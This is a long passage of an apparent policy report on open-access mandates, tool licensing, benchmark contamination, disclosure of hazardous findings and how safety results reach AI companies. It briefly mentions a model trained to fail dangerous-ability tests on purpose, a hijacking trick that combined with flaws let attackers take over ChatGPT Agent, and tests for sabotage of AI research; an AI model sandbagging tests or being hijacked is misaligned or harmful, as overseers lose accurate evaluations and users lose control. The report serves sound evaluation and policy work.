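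The wider American policy comes from *Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research*, a memorandum that Alondra Nelson, then acting head of the White House science office, sent to federal agencies in August 2022. A 2013 memorandum had let publishers keep papers behind a paywall for a year. Nelson recommended that agencies end this delay by 31 December 2025. According to the American Institute of Physics, the new guidance also covers the data that other researchers need to validate a paper's findings.

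The policy outlasted the Biden administration, but agencies have adopted it unevenly. SPARC, a group that campaigns for open access, counted 20 agencies with updated policies in force by May 2026 and nine that had not published one. The nine include the Defense Department, which contains DARPA, and NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre, so papers from those two presumably remain under the older rules. NSF's rule took effect in January 2026 but covers only new awards, so papers from older grants can still be slow to become freely available.

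### British and European rules

UKRI has required immediate open access to peer-reviewed articles since April 2022. Authors normally have to use the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the authors. Each article must also include a statement about access to the underlying data, even if the data are not available to others. The policy applies to research that UKRI funds, so it does not automatically cover an Alignment Project grant that the science ministry pays for directly.

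Horizon Europe requires participants to release their papers, normally under CC BY, and to write a plan for managing their data. They must also deposit the data under an open licence unless they have a good reason to keep them closed. The rule on software is much weaker. Participants must tell readers which tools are needed to check a paper's conclusions, but the general terms don't require them to supply those tools. The Commission can reduce a grant if a participant breaks the rules, which is a stronger means of enforcement than most data policies have.

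### What a paper mandate adds when researchers already post preprints

The best evidence that paper mandates work comes from the 2008 NIH rule. Bryan and Ozcan (2021) found in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* that the rule raised the share of funded articles that were free to read by 50 percentage points. They then counted citations in the body of patents, where inventors describe what they built on. These are a better guide to what inventors read than front-page citations, many of which lawyers and examiners add. After 2008, patents cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often, while citations to comparable research without NIH funding showed no such change.

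*The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Scientific Research and Technological Development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect for the Department of Energy. From 2014, the department's 17 national laboratories had to publish their peer-reviewed articles without a paywall. In a dataset of more than 300,000 publications, articles under the mandate were used 42% more in patents.

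Both studies measure what happens when companies without journal subscriptions gain access to papers. In AI, most of that access already exists, because researchers post preprints and the main machine learning conferences put their proceedings online for free. If the effect on patents is proportional to the change in access, a mandate that raised free access by five percentage points instead of 50 would increase patent citations by only about 1% to 3%. This rough calculation suggests that a mandate would add little.

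Nobody appears to have measured the effect of requiring open papers in computer science. Steve Lawrence reported in 2001 that computer science papers available free online received 336% more citations than papers that weren't, but that may be because authors posted their best work. Philip Davis later tested in other fields whether free access increases citations, by having 36 journals make randomly chosen articles free. Readers downloaded the free articles more often, but researchers cited them no more often than the rest.

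Paper mandates still help in some cases. Safety research sometimes appears in medical, legal or security journals that charge for access. Marcum notes that articles by NIH's own scientists, which have no US copyright, still end up behind paywalls, and a preprint rule would fix that cheaply. But all these rules apply only once someone has written a paper. A team can abandon a failed test, or agree with a company to keep the results private, without breaking any paper mandate.

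Ryus and Melnick (2026) argue in *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* that the policy lets more people read research but could leave fewer able to publish it, because many journals charge authors for open access. This is less of a problem in machine learning, where the main conferences don't charge authors per paper and posting a preprint is free.

### Missing code and data

Code and data are much harder to get than papers. Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo examined 400 papers presented at two leading AI conferences in the mid-2010s and found that 6% shared the code for their methods and about a third shared their test data. Sharing has become much more common since then, partly because conferences began to ask for code and data.

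How a rule requires sharing makes a large difference. In 2011 the journal *Science* began requiring authors to supply data and code to readers who asked. Victoria Stodden, Jennifer Seiler and Zhaokun Ma later requested data and code for 204 of the journal's papers. They received usable material for 44% and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of only 26%. Compliance was even lower among biomedical researchers who had stated in their articles that they would share data on request. Mirko Gabelica and colleagues contacted the researchers behind almost 1,800 such articles, and 7% shared their data.

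In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, told authors that it expected code with accepted papers but didn't require it. The share of accepted papers with a link to code rose from about half the year before to about three-quarters. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, and a link doesn't prove that the code runs. Still, NeurIPS asked when authors wanted something from the conference, and anyone could see whether the link was there. This supports the idea of withholding a grant's last payment until the code is public.

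Missing code matters less when other researchers can reimplement the method. Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with about 64%. Coding agents have probably made such work much easier. But they can't recover thousands of labelled examples that a team never released, and retraining a model to obtain its weights may cost more than the original grant. Mandates for safety research should therefore prioritise data and trained artefacts, where the security risk allows, and then code.

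### CLARA, a mandate for open code

DARPA's CLARA programme requires open code. It funds systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning (software that derives conclusions by logical rules) so that people can verify how a system reached its answer. DARPA's *CLARA* lists medicine, finance, wargaming and weapons coordination among the possible uses. Each team can receive up to $2 million, and all awards are other transactions, according to SamSearch's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026). DARPA could therefore set its own terms.

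DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that applicants should open-source the software and algorithms they develop. DARPA also has a "very strong preference" for open data. According to Almeida's *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works* (2026), the licence must be friendly to commercial use, with Apache 2.0 preferred.

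CLARA's structure may enforce this better than the wording does. One part of the programme funds a shared library that combines the other teams' tools, and attending the programme's hackathons is one of the teams' payment milestones. If a team's code were missing or broken, other people in the programme would find out while DARPA was still paying, whereas in most grant schemes nobody needs the code to work.

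It is too early to know what CLARA's teams will release, because proposals closed only in April 2026. The word "should" leaves some room for exceptions, and it isn't clear whether "software" includes the weights of models the teams train. The awards last two years, and the published terms include no money for maintaining the code afterward.

### What each licence lets a frontier developer do

Suppose the university in the earlier example releases its detector for hidden abilities under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. A frontier developer could then do almost anything with the detector, as long as it keeps the copyright notice when it passes the code on. It wouldn't have to share its improvements.

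Copyleft licences such as the GPL would keep only some improvements public, because the GPL's duty to share source code applies only to those who distribute the program. A developer that tests models on its own servers can improve the detector and keep the improvements secret. Version 3 of the GPL covers a program's output only if the output is itself a covered work, so it normally wouldn't cover the weights of the developer's models either.

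The Affero GPL (AGPL) closes part of this gap by requiring anyone who modifies the program and lets outsiders interact with it over a network to offer those users the source. This wouldn't affect private testing, but a developer that used the detector to screen customers' messages might worry, because a lawyer could argue that the customers were interacting with it. Google bans AGPL code internally. A funder that chose the AGPL for a safety tool would therefore lose some users, and would seldom get improvements back from the rest.

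Use-restricted licences forbid certain users or purposes. Some allow only non-commercial use, which would leave a company unsure whether it could use the licensed material to test a model it sells. Others ban a list of harmful uses, which can unintentionally block safety work. For example, a clause against generating malware, read literally, might forbid testing whether a model can write it. Meta's licence for its Llama models required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release to ask Meta for permission. None of these licences meets the usual definition of open source, which rules out discrimination against any field of use, so they wouldn't satisfy an ordinary open-source mandate.

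| Licence | Test its own models privately | Build the tool into a closed product | Keep its improvements secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Yes | Yes, with the copyright notice | Yes |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes, with a licence to contributors' relevant patents | Yes, with the notices | Yes |
| GPL | Yes | No, if customers receive copies | Yes, until it gives someone a copy |
| AGPL | Yes | No, if customers receive copies | Only if outsiders neither receive the modified tool nor interact with it |
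| Non-commercial | Doubtful | No | Depends on the terms |
| List of banned uses | Usually | Usually, if it passes the restrictions on | Usually |

A permissive licence is the best default for a tool whose main benefit comes from wide use. Apache 2.0 is slightly better than MIT because it covers patents.

### Inspect and its users

The British government similarly chose the MIT licence for Inspect to build trust and encourage wide participation, according to OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024). A researcher gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test on a model. UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation lists support for more than 20 model providers.

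Several organisations have built their work on Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The evaluation group METR runs its tests on a platform it built on top of Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed code.

The best evidence that a frontier developer uses Inspect comes from Anthropic. The Decoder reported that the company built Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour, on Inspect. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and released it as open source. AISI now uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research, so the British government got free use of a better tool that its own software had helped a company build. Inspect's MIT licence didn't require Anthropic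 to release Petri.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that helps develop Inspect and was founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. Anthropic reasoned that other companies would trust the results more if no AI developer controlled the tool. AISI's playbook describes the working methods and infrastructure around its tests, which most teams never write down. Few mandates cover such know-how, so releasing it is one of the more useful things a public institute can do.

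### Who pays for upkeep

AISI launched Inspect Evals, a companion library of ready-made tests, in November 2024 with the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit that took over its management. Many of the tests began as research code written for one paper. After release, they break when the software they depend on changes, and sometimes they keep running but give different results without anyone noticing.

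In a 2025 appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, Arcadia reported that users at the British and American institutes had run into such faults. Some users didn't trust the tests and did their own checks, which duplicated work. Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for three full-time staff but received a three-month contract for £53,000, enough for 1.2 full-time staff. Individual donors supplied the missing $50,000. Two of them, Marius Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda, said a larger funder should take over.

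Three staff would have cost £90,000 for the three months, or £360,000 a year. The annual figure is less than the average Alignment Project grant and about 0.5% of AISI's planned budget for 2025/26. AISI paid for far more expensive things that year, so the shortage probably reflects how governments budget. Fixing a broken test gets little attention compared with announcing a new research grant.

The library now has more than 200 tests and a new maintainer, the London non-profit Generality Labs. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the project accepts code only from people it has approved in advance, though others can report faults. Reviewing outsiders' code had taken up much of the maintainers' time, which may explain the change. A public body can't plan around volunteers' help either, because it is hard to predict. One outside contributor, also funded through Manifund, planned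 to work on Inspect for two months but stayed for seven and had 56 changes accepted.

Funders could put a small part of each grant into a shared fund for maintaining code. If the Alignment Project had set aside 5% of its £27 million, the resulting £1.35 million would have paid for Inspect Evals at the three-person level for almost four years. A shared fund is better than giving each project its own maintenance money, because most research code never gets users and doesn't need maintaining.

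### Do open tools subsidise the richest companies?

The main objection to open mandates is that the largest companies gain the most from them. A frontier developer has the engineers and computing power to use a free tool immediately, and would otherwise have to build its own. Taxpayers then subsidize a company that spends billions of dollars a year.

The objection is right about who benefits, but charging for access would make things worse. A fee large enough to matter to a frontier developer would exclude universities and small evaluators. A developer that didn't want to pay could write its own version or skip the test, which would defeat the purpose of funding it. Small organisations also gain a lot relative to their size. Apollo, for example, said Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build.

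The objection is stronger when a tool mostly improves the product. If a publicly funded training method makes models cheaper as well as safer, developers would have paid for it themselves, so the public has less reason to give it away. The objection also applies to upkeep, since a company that relies on a public tool can reasonably help pay for it. A maintainer could charge large users for fast support while keeping the code free. But the maintainer might then fix paying customers' problems first, so public money should still cover basic maintenance.

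## Test sets and hazardous findings that cannot simply be published

Openness mandates make sense because most research results do more good as more people get them, but safety research has two exceptions. A test of an AI model becomes less useful once models have trained on its questions, and a finding about how to misuse a model may help attackers more than defenders. A funder that allows for these exceptions has to decide who may keep a publicly funded result secret.

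### How published questions get into training data

A test can leak into training data without anyone cheating. Researchers post the questions and answers online so that others can run the test, and other people copy them into code, papers and tutorials. AI developers collect training text from much of the public web, and their filters miss reformatted copies. If a question appears often enough in that text, the model can learn to reproduce it along with the answer. Its score on the test then reflects memory as well as skill.

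Some tests use problems whose answers are already public. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming tasks built from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used one of its models to question a version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or details of the task description for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same.

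*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks (standard tests) and four base models, which have had only their initial training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of them had appeared in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of the original problems.

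The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. Models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost less than two points. The 16.6-point drop probably overstates the inflation, since ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those problems without seeing them first. But the method also doesn't count anything the model memorised but didn't recite.

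*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar result from a controlled experiment. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six tests. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the first.

Leaks may matter less for comparing models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions. Contamination raised scores fairly evenly, so the ranking rarely changed. ERNIE looks like the uneven case that they consider rare. Their result should reassure a customer choosing between two models, but a government testing for a dangerous ability needs the absolute score to judge whether a model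 has crossed some threshold.

Whether a leak makes models look safer or more dangerous than they are also depends on the test. Leaked answers to a test of dangerous knowledge make models look more dangerous, which at least errs on the side of caution, while leaked questions from a test of honest behaviour make them look safer. A developer that knew the questions in a test of dangerous abilities could even train its model to fail on purpose.

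### Who should hold the secret questions

OpenAI recommends putting a password on public test files and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for when they filter their training data. Both are easy to do, but they depend on developers' cooperation, and the string does not protect copies reposted without it.

A held-out test set gives stronger protection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built one called PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI (2026) used it with eight other benchmarks to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months according to DeepSeek's own figures.

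Contamination may not explain much of that difference. DeepSeek V4 scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on PortBench, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped slightly further, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may be harder. DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, and CAISI chose different ones.

The holder of a secret test should have no model to sell and no interest in the score. CAISI meets the first condition. When it tested DeepSeek's model, it could also keep its questions from the company, because the weights were public and CAISI ran the model on cloud hardware it controlled. When a model's weights are private, the evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Contracts may forbid the developer to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether it has, so a held-out set becomes less trustworthy each time someone uses it on a closed model.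 According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), existing methods of outside testing protected evaluators' privacy particularly poorly.

A neutral host could let evaluators test a model without publishing their questions or giving them to the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. The test runs inside a sealed computing environment that neither side can look into. The evaluator never sees the weights and Google never sees the questions, so each can keep ownership of its own material. But the environment runs on Google's cloud, so the evaluators still rely on the developer's infrastructure, with cryptographic checks on what it is doing. A host with no stake in the model would be better.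 CAISI has signed a research agreement on similar methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that also took part in the Google trial.

Partial release lets outsiders inspect a sample of the questions while the rest stay secret. Whoever holds the secret questions should pick the public sample at random, since a hand-picked one could hide the worst questions. The software that runs the test can be fully public. CAISI, for example, ran its agent tests with an agent built into Inspect and kept only the PortBench tasks private. An openness mandate can therefore require release of the code and exempt the questions.

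Refreshing a test is hard because rewording the questions does little. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of 20 ways to update a test, tried on five tests and ten models. No method that kept the meaning of the questions gave a significant improvement on all five tests. Changing the task itself has a larger effect. When researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, though some of the new versions may also have been harder.

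Refreshing a test set usefully means writing new questions every year. A university with a six-month grant can't do that, so a permanent institute is the better owner. The institute can publish each set of questions once it stops using them.

Some tests do not depend on secrecy. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on mathematical problems that nobody had solved, so there were no answers to leak. By late October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, all after the tested models' training data ended. This approach works only when a computer or an expert can recognise a correct answer to an open question. It would be hard to write an equivalent test of whether a model deceives its users.

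Keeping a test set secret protects against only one problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that answers can also leak while a test is running, for example when an AI agent with internet access looks them up. Scores also depend on the tools and the number of attempts that evaluators allow, which they often don't report.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, shows what can happen when an AI developer owns the secret part of a test. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, having approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before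 OpenAI announced its o3 model.

OpenAI advertised a score of 25.2% for o3 on a math benchmark it had funded, when the previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, reportedly without knowing about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, though only verbally, and it may well have kept that promise. But a developer that can see a test can use it to choose between versions of its model, which raises the score without any training on the questions.

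Epoch AI responded by setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI still owns these problems. Epoch AI can test any company's model on the commissioned problems and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show another developer the questions, so a rival that thinks a question is wrong has no way to check.

A publicly funded test set could go wrong in a similar way. Under the Alignment Project's standard terms, a university would own the questions and might sell one developer privileged access to them. If the government instead bought the questions under a service contract, as the EU's AI Office appears to do with some of its technical work, a body with no model of its own would own them. Buying test sets is probably better than funding them through grants, even though the public body must then pay for upkeep.

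### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Other findings are risky to publish because of what readers could do with them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether publishing AI research would prevent more misuse than it causes. The answer depends mainly on four questions:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it elsewhere?
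- Are they able to understand it and put it to use?
- Is there a fix, or could defenders find one if they knew about the problem?
- How costly would it be to get the fix to everyone who needs it?

The first two questions together suggest that the most skilled attackers gain little from a paper, because they could do the research themselves, and the least skilled can't use it. Publication adds most to the danger from people in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The answers to the other two questions determine whether defenders can make good use of the warning.

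Publishing ordinary software flaws often does more good than harm. Attackers may find a flaw on their own, and the software's maker can usually write a patch and distribute it easily through automatic updates. Security researchers therefore tend to tell the maker privately, wait, and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same practice suits AI. If a paper makes it easier to produce convincing fake news, for example, no software update can stop readers from being fooled.

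Flaws in AI models fall somewhere between these cases. Further training often weakens a fault without removing it, and the same fault may exist in rivals' models. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which is faster than most software updates, but it can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Telling the developer first and publishing later is therefore a reasonable rule for closed models, but it does much less for open ones, because an attacker can keep the old version. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI think that programmes for reporting flaws could help with AI too, but they warned that sorting the reports takes a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

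Authors also tend to judge their own paper in isolation. Each can truthfully argue that one more paper makes little difference, but if they all publish for that reason, attackers end up with a whole literature. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that authors ask what rule they would want everyone in the field to follow.

This analysis also applies to parts of a paper. Suppose a team finds that a model can help with a dangerous task. Policymakers need to know the result and how confident the team is in it. The exact prompts would help an attacker more than the result would, and a funder can let the team publish the result without them.

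### How public institutes release their findings

Public institutes already divide their findings in roughly this way. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the British institute's stated policy in 2024 was to publish selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) publicly reported that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially on simulated attacks with many stages. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability.

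A summary like this gives outsiders evidence they can use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence when sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. It concluded that the model's jump in exploiting software flaws was real, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Without any independent test results, the argument would have depended much more on the company's word.

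Some findings go to developers first. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how its researchers looked for weaknesses in the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and reported them to the companies. Both companies published their own accounts in September 2025. Reporting to developers first gives them time to fix problems, but it also lets them frame the findings for the public. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI uses its findings to strengthen safeguards together with companies. The public gets a report on general trends, which helps readers see where the technology is going but not judge a particular product.

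In the US, CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other parts of government. Classification suits a test that contains weapons information, but it also prevents most academic researchers from checking the work, and it can last long after the danger has passed.

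Delay is the mildest restriction if someone sets a date. CAISI says it plans to describe PortBench in depth "in the future", which sets no date. A better rule would be to publish on a fixed day unless someone gives written reasons for waiting longer.

### What secrecy can hide

The objection to these arrangements is that secrecy hides faulty work as well as dangerous work. In May 2026, about 18 months after FrontierMath's launch, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Companies and journalists had quoted scores from the test throughout that period. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the group eventually corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total.

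Openness doesn't guarantee quality either. SWE-bench Verified was public from the start, and it also took OpenAI about 18 months to report that at least 82 of the 500 tasks had serious flaws. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. But anyone can check OpenAI's claims against the public tasks, while outsiders mostly have to trust that FrontierMath's old problems were wrong and the new ones are correct.

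Secrecy also makes it easier to hide bad news. In October 2024 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, helped run an exercise in which researchers looked for weaknesses in several companies' AI systems. NIST never released their finished report, as one participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST declined to comment, so the motive is uncertain. A former employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too.

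The government more readily publicized a result that suited it. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick promoted the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The finding may be sound, but readers who see only the results a department likes can't tell how typical they are.

Institutes could reduce this problem without revealing anything dangerous. They could announce each evaluation before they know the result, so that people would notice a missing report. CAISI took a step in this direction with DeepSeek V4 by choosing its benchmarks in advance, although it didn't list the models when it announced the 40 evaluations. An institute could also share its secret questions with a counterpart abroad, which could look for errors and repeat the test.

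### Who decides what to withhold

Authors usually understand a finding best, but they gain most from publishing it. Leaving the decision to them also lets the least cautious team decide for everyone. If ten teams independently make the same dangerous discovery and each has a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

Funders can compare findings across many projects and put conditions in grants. AISI already decides publication restrictions on Alignment Project grants case by case. But an official may lose their job for approving a harmful paper and is unlikely to be blamed for withholding a useful one, so funders are likely to withhold too much. The NIST report suggests that politics can add to the problem.

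Universities have more reason to defend publication, since their researchers' careers depend on it. But probably few of them employ anyone who can judge whether a finding about an AI model is dangerous, so a university might approve everything, or leave the decision to lawyers who mainly want to avoid trouble with a sponsor. If the study used a company's model, the company may also have a contractual say over the paper.

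An independent panel would have fewer conflicts of interest. The *International AI Safety Report* shows that governments can pay for expert work without controlling it. Bengio and colleagues explain that the chair and writers had full discretion over the content. The advisers, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback. AISI staff helped run the secretariat. But that report summarises existing research and appears about once a year. A panel on hazardous findings would have to read unpublished work and answer within weeks, and many qualified experts work for AI developers or depend on them for access.

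The most likely problem with a panel is delay, especially for grants that last only four to six months. A funder could prevent most of it by letting the author publish if the panel hasn't objected within, say, 30 days. If the panel does object, it should have to give the author its reasons and review the decision after a year, because by then a developer may have fixed the flaw or someone else may have published it.

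## How results pass between public researchers and AI companies

Publishing a safety result makes it available to every developer, but someone inside a company still has to notice it, rebuild it on the company's systems and keep using it. Results reach companies through papers, shared tools, new staff, technical standards and joint testing with governments. In return, public researchers mainly need access to the companies' models, and the terms of that access can limit what they publish.

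### How sparse autoencoders reached three companies

Three companies have publicly adopted sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, so the tool's spread is easy to date. A language model handles more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One that Anthropic examined responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that describes the same activity using a few "features" from a very long list, many of which a person can name.

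Suppose x is the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one point. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, mostly zeros, then uses f to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

The idea came from publicly funded brain science. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, with grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health, showed that describing photographs with as few elements as possible produces patterns like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In 2021 Olshausen and colleagues tried a similar approach on a language model.

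On 15 September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, several of them independent researchers, posted a paper that applied sparse autoencoders to small open language models. Anthropic published similar results on its own tiny model about three weeks later. The gap is too short for copying, so both groups were probably building on the same open literature. In May 2024 Anthropic, with Cunningham now among its co-authors, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions of features. OpenAI followed in June with GPT-4, using a variant that two University of Toronto researchers had described in 2013. At the end of July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models.

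Three rival companies had published work on the method within ten months, and none of them seems to have needed a licence. Even if Olshausen and Field had patented their approach in 1996, the patent would have expired by about 2016, before anyone wanted it for this purpose. Ideas that are free to use can still be adopted slowly. This one was available for 25 years before anyone tried it on a language model, and large-scale use had to wait for companies that could pay for it. Gemma Scope took about 15% as much computing as training the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

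Ownership had more effect on the trained autoencoders. Each one works only with the model whose activity it learned from, and Anthropic and OpenAI didn't release the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Outsiders could read about the features in those models but couldn't check them. But OpenAI released its code and some autoencoders for GPT-2, a much older model. DeepMind could release a full set of autoencoders for Gemma because anyone could already download that model.

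Publishing results also helped when the method performed poorly. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler classifier at detecting harmful requests, and that it would work on them less. Other laboratories could consider this before spending their own money on the method.

### Hiring, standards and joint testing

A paper gives every developer the same information, but a company that hires its lead author also gains the author's know-how, as Anthropic did with Cunningham. AISI gained know-how in the same way when it hired Joseph Bloom, who built SAELens, an open library for training sparse autoencoders, to work on interpretability.

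Hiring may spread results more than joint research does. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found surprisingly few papers with authors from both leading companies and leading universities, but noted that experts constantly move between the two. Employment contracts can slow this movement. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, but British courts enforce reasonable ones. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain from working for rivals for up to a year. A delay that long probably hinders the spread of AI know-how more than most patents do.

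Standards bring research results to companies whose staff never read the original paper. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign its safety chapter to test their riskiest models with up-to-date methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. A good public test could become one that signatories are expected to run. Setting standards is slow, and it can recreate the table-saw makers' problem, where a rule requires a patented method. Standards bodies usually ask participants to disclose such patents and license them on reasonable terms, but companies may still have to pay a fee.

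Joint testing is the fastest channel. CAISI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements because of its research with AISI. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but other developers had only its blog post to learn from.

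### What is public about access agreements

Governments can do this testing only if developers let them. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. When CAISI announced the newer agreements in May 2026, it said developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets testers see what a model can do without first having to get past its safeguards.

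The contracts don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may read a report before publication, ask for changes or end the testing if it dislikes the result.

METR, a non-governmental evaluation group, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said this was not true of its other published reports. OpenAI had shared sensitive information about how it trained the model, and the approval may have changed nothing of substance. But readers could consider whether it affected the report only because METR disclosed the requirement. Strauss and colleagues describe corporate approval of publications as typical of academic partnerships with AI companies, though they did not survey the contracts.

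The best data on delayed publication come from biomedicine. David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 2,167 life scientists at American universities in the 1990s. About 20% had held back results for more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Of these, 46% did so to allow time for a patent application, and 28% to slow the spread of unwelcome results. Scientists with industry ties were more likely to delay.

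Patents should cause less delay in AI safety than in biomedicine because AI safety researchers rarely apply for them. The wish to hold back bad news could cause more, since a public test may embarrass a company whose product is already on sale. Six months is also a long delay in AI, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. NIH has long treated 30 to 60 days as a reasonable delay for biomedical partners that want to file a patent. A safety funder could give a company 30 days to point out confidential information, with no right to approve the conclusions.

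Even an agreement without any such restriction doesn't ensure that a public body will publish. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so developers may know what the government expects of them while outside researchers don't.

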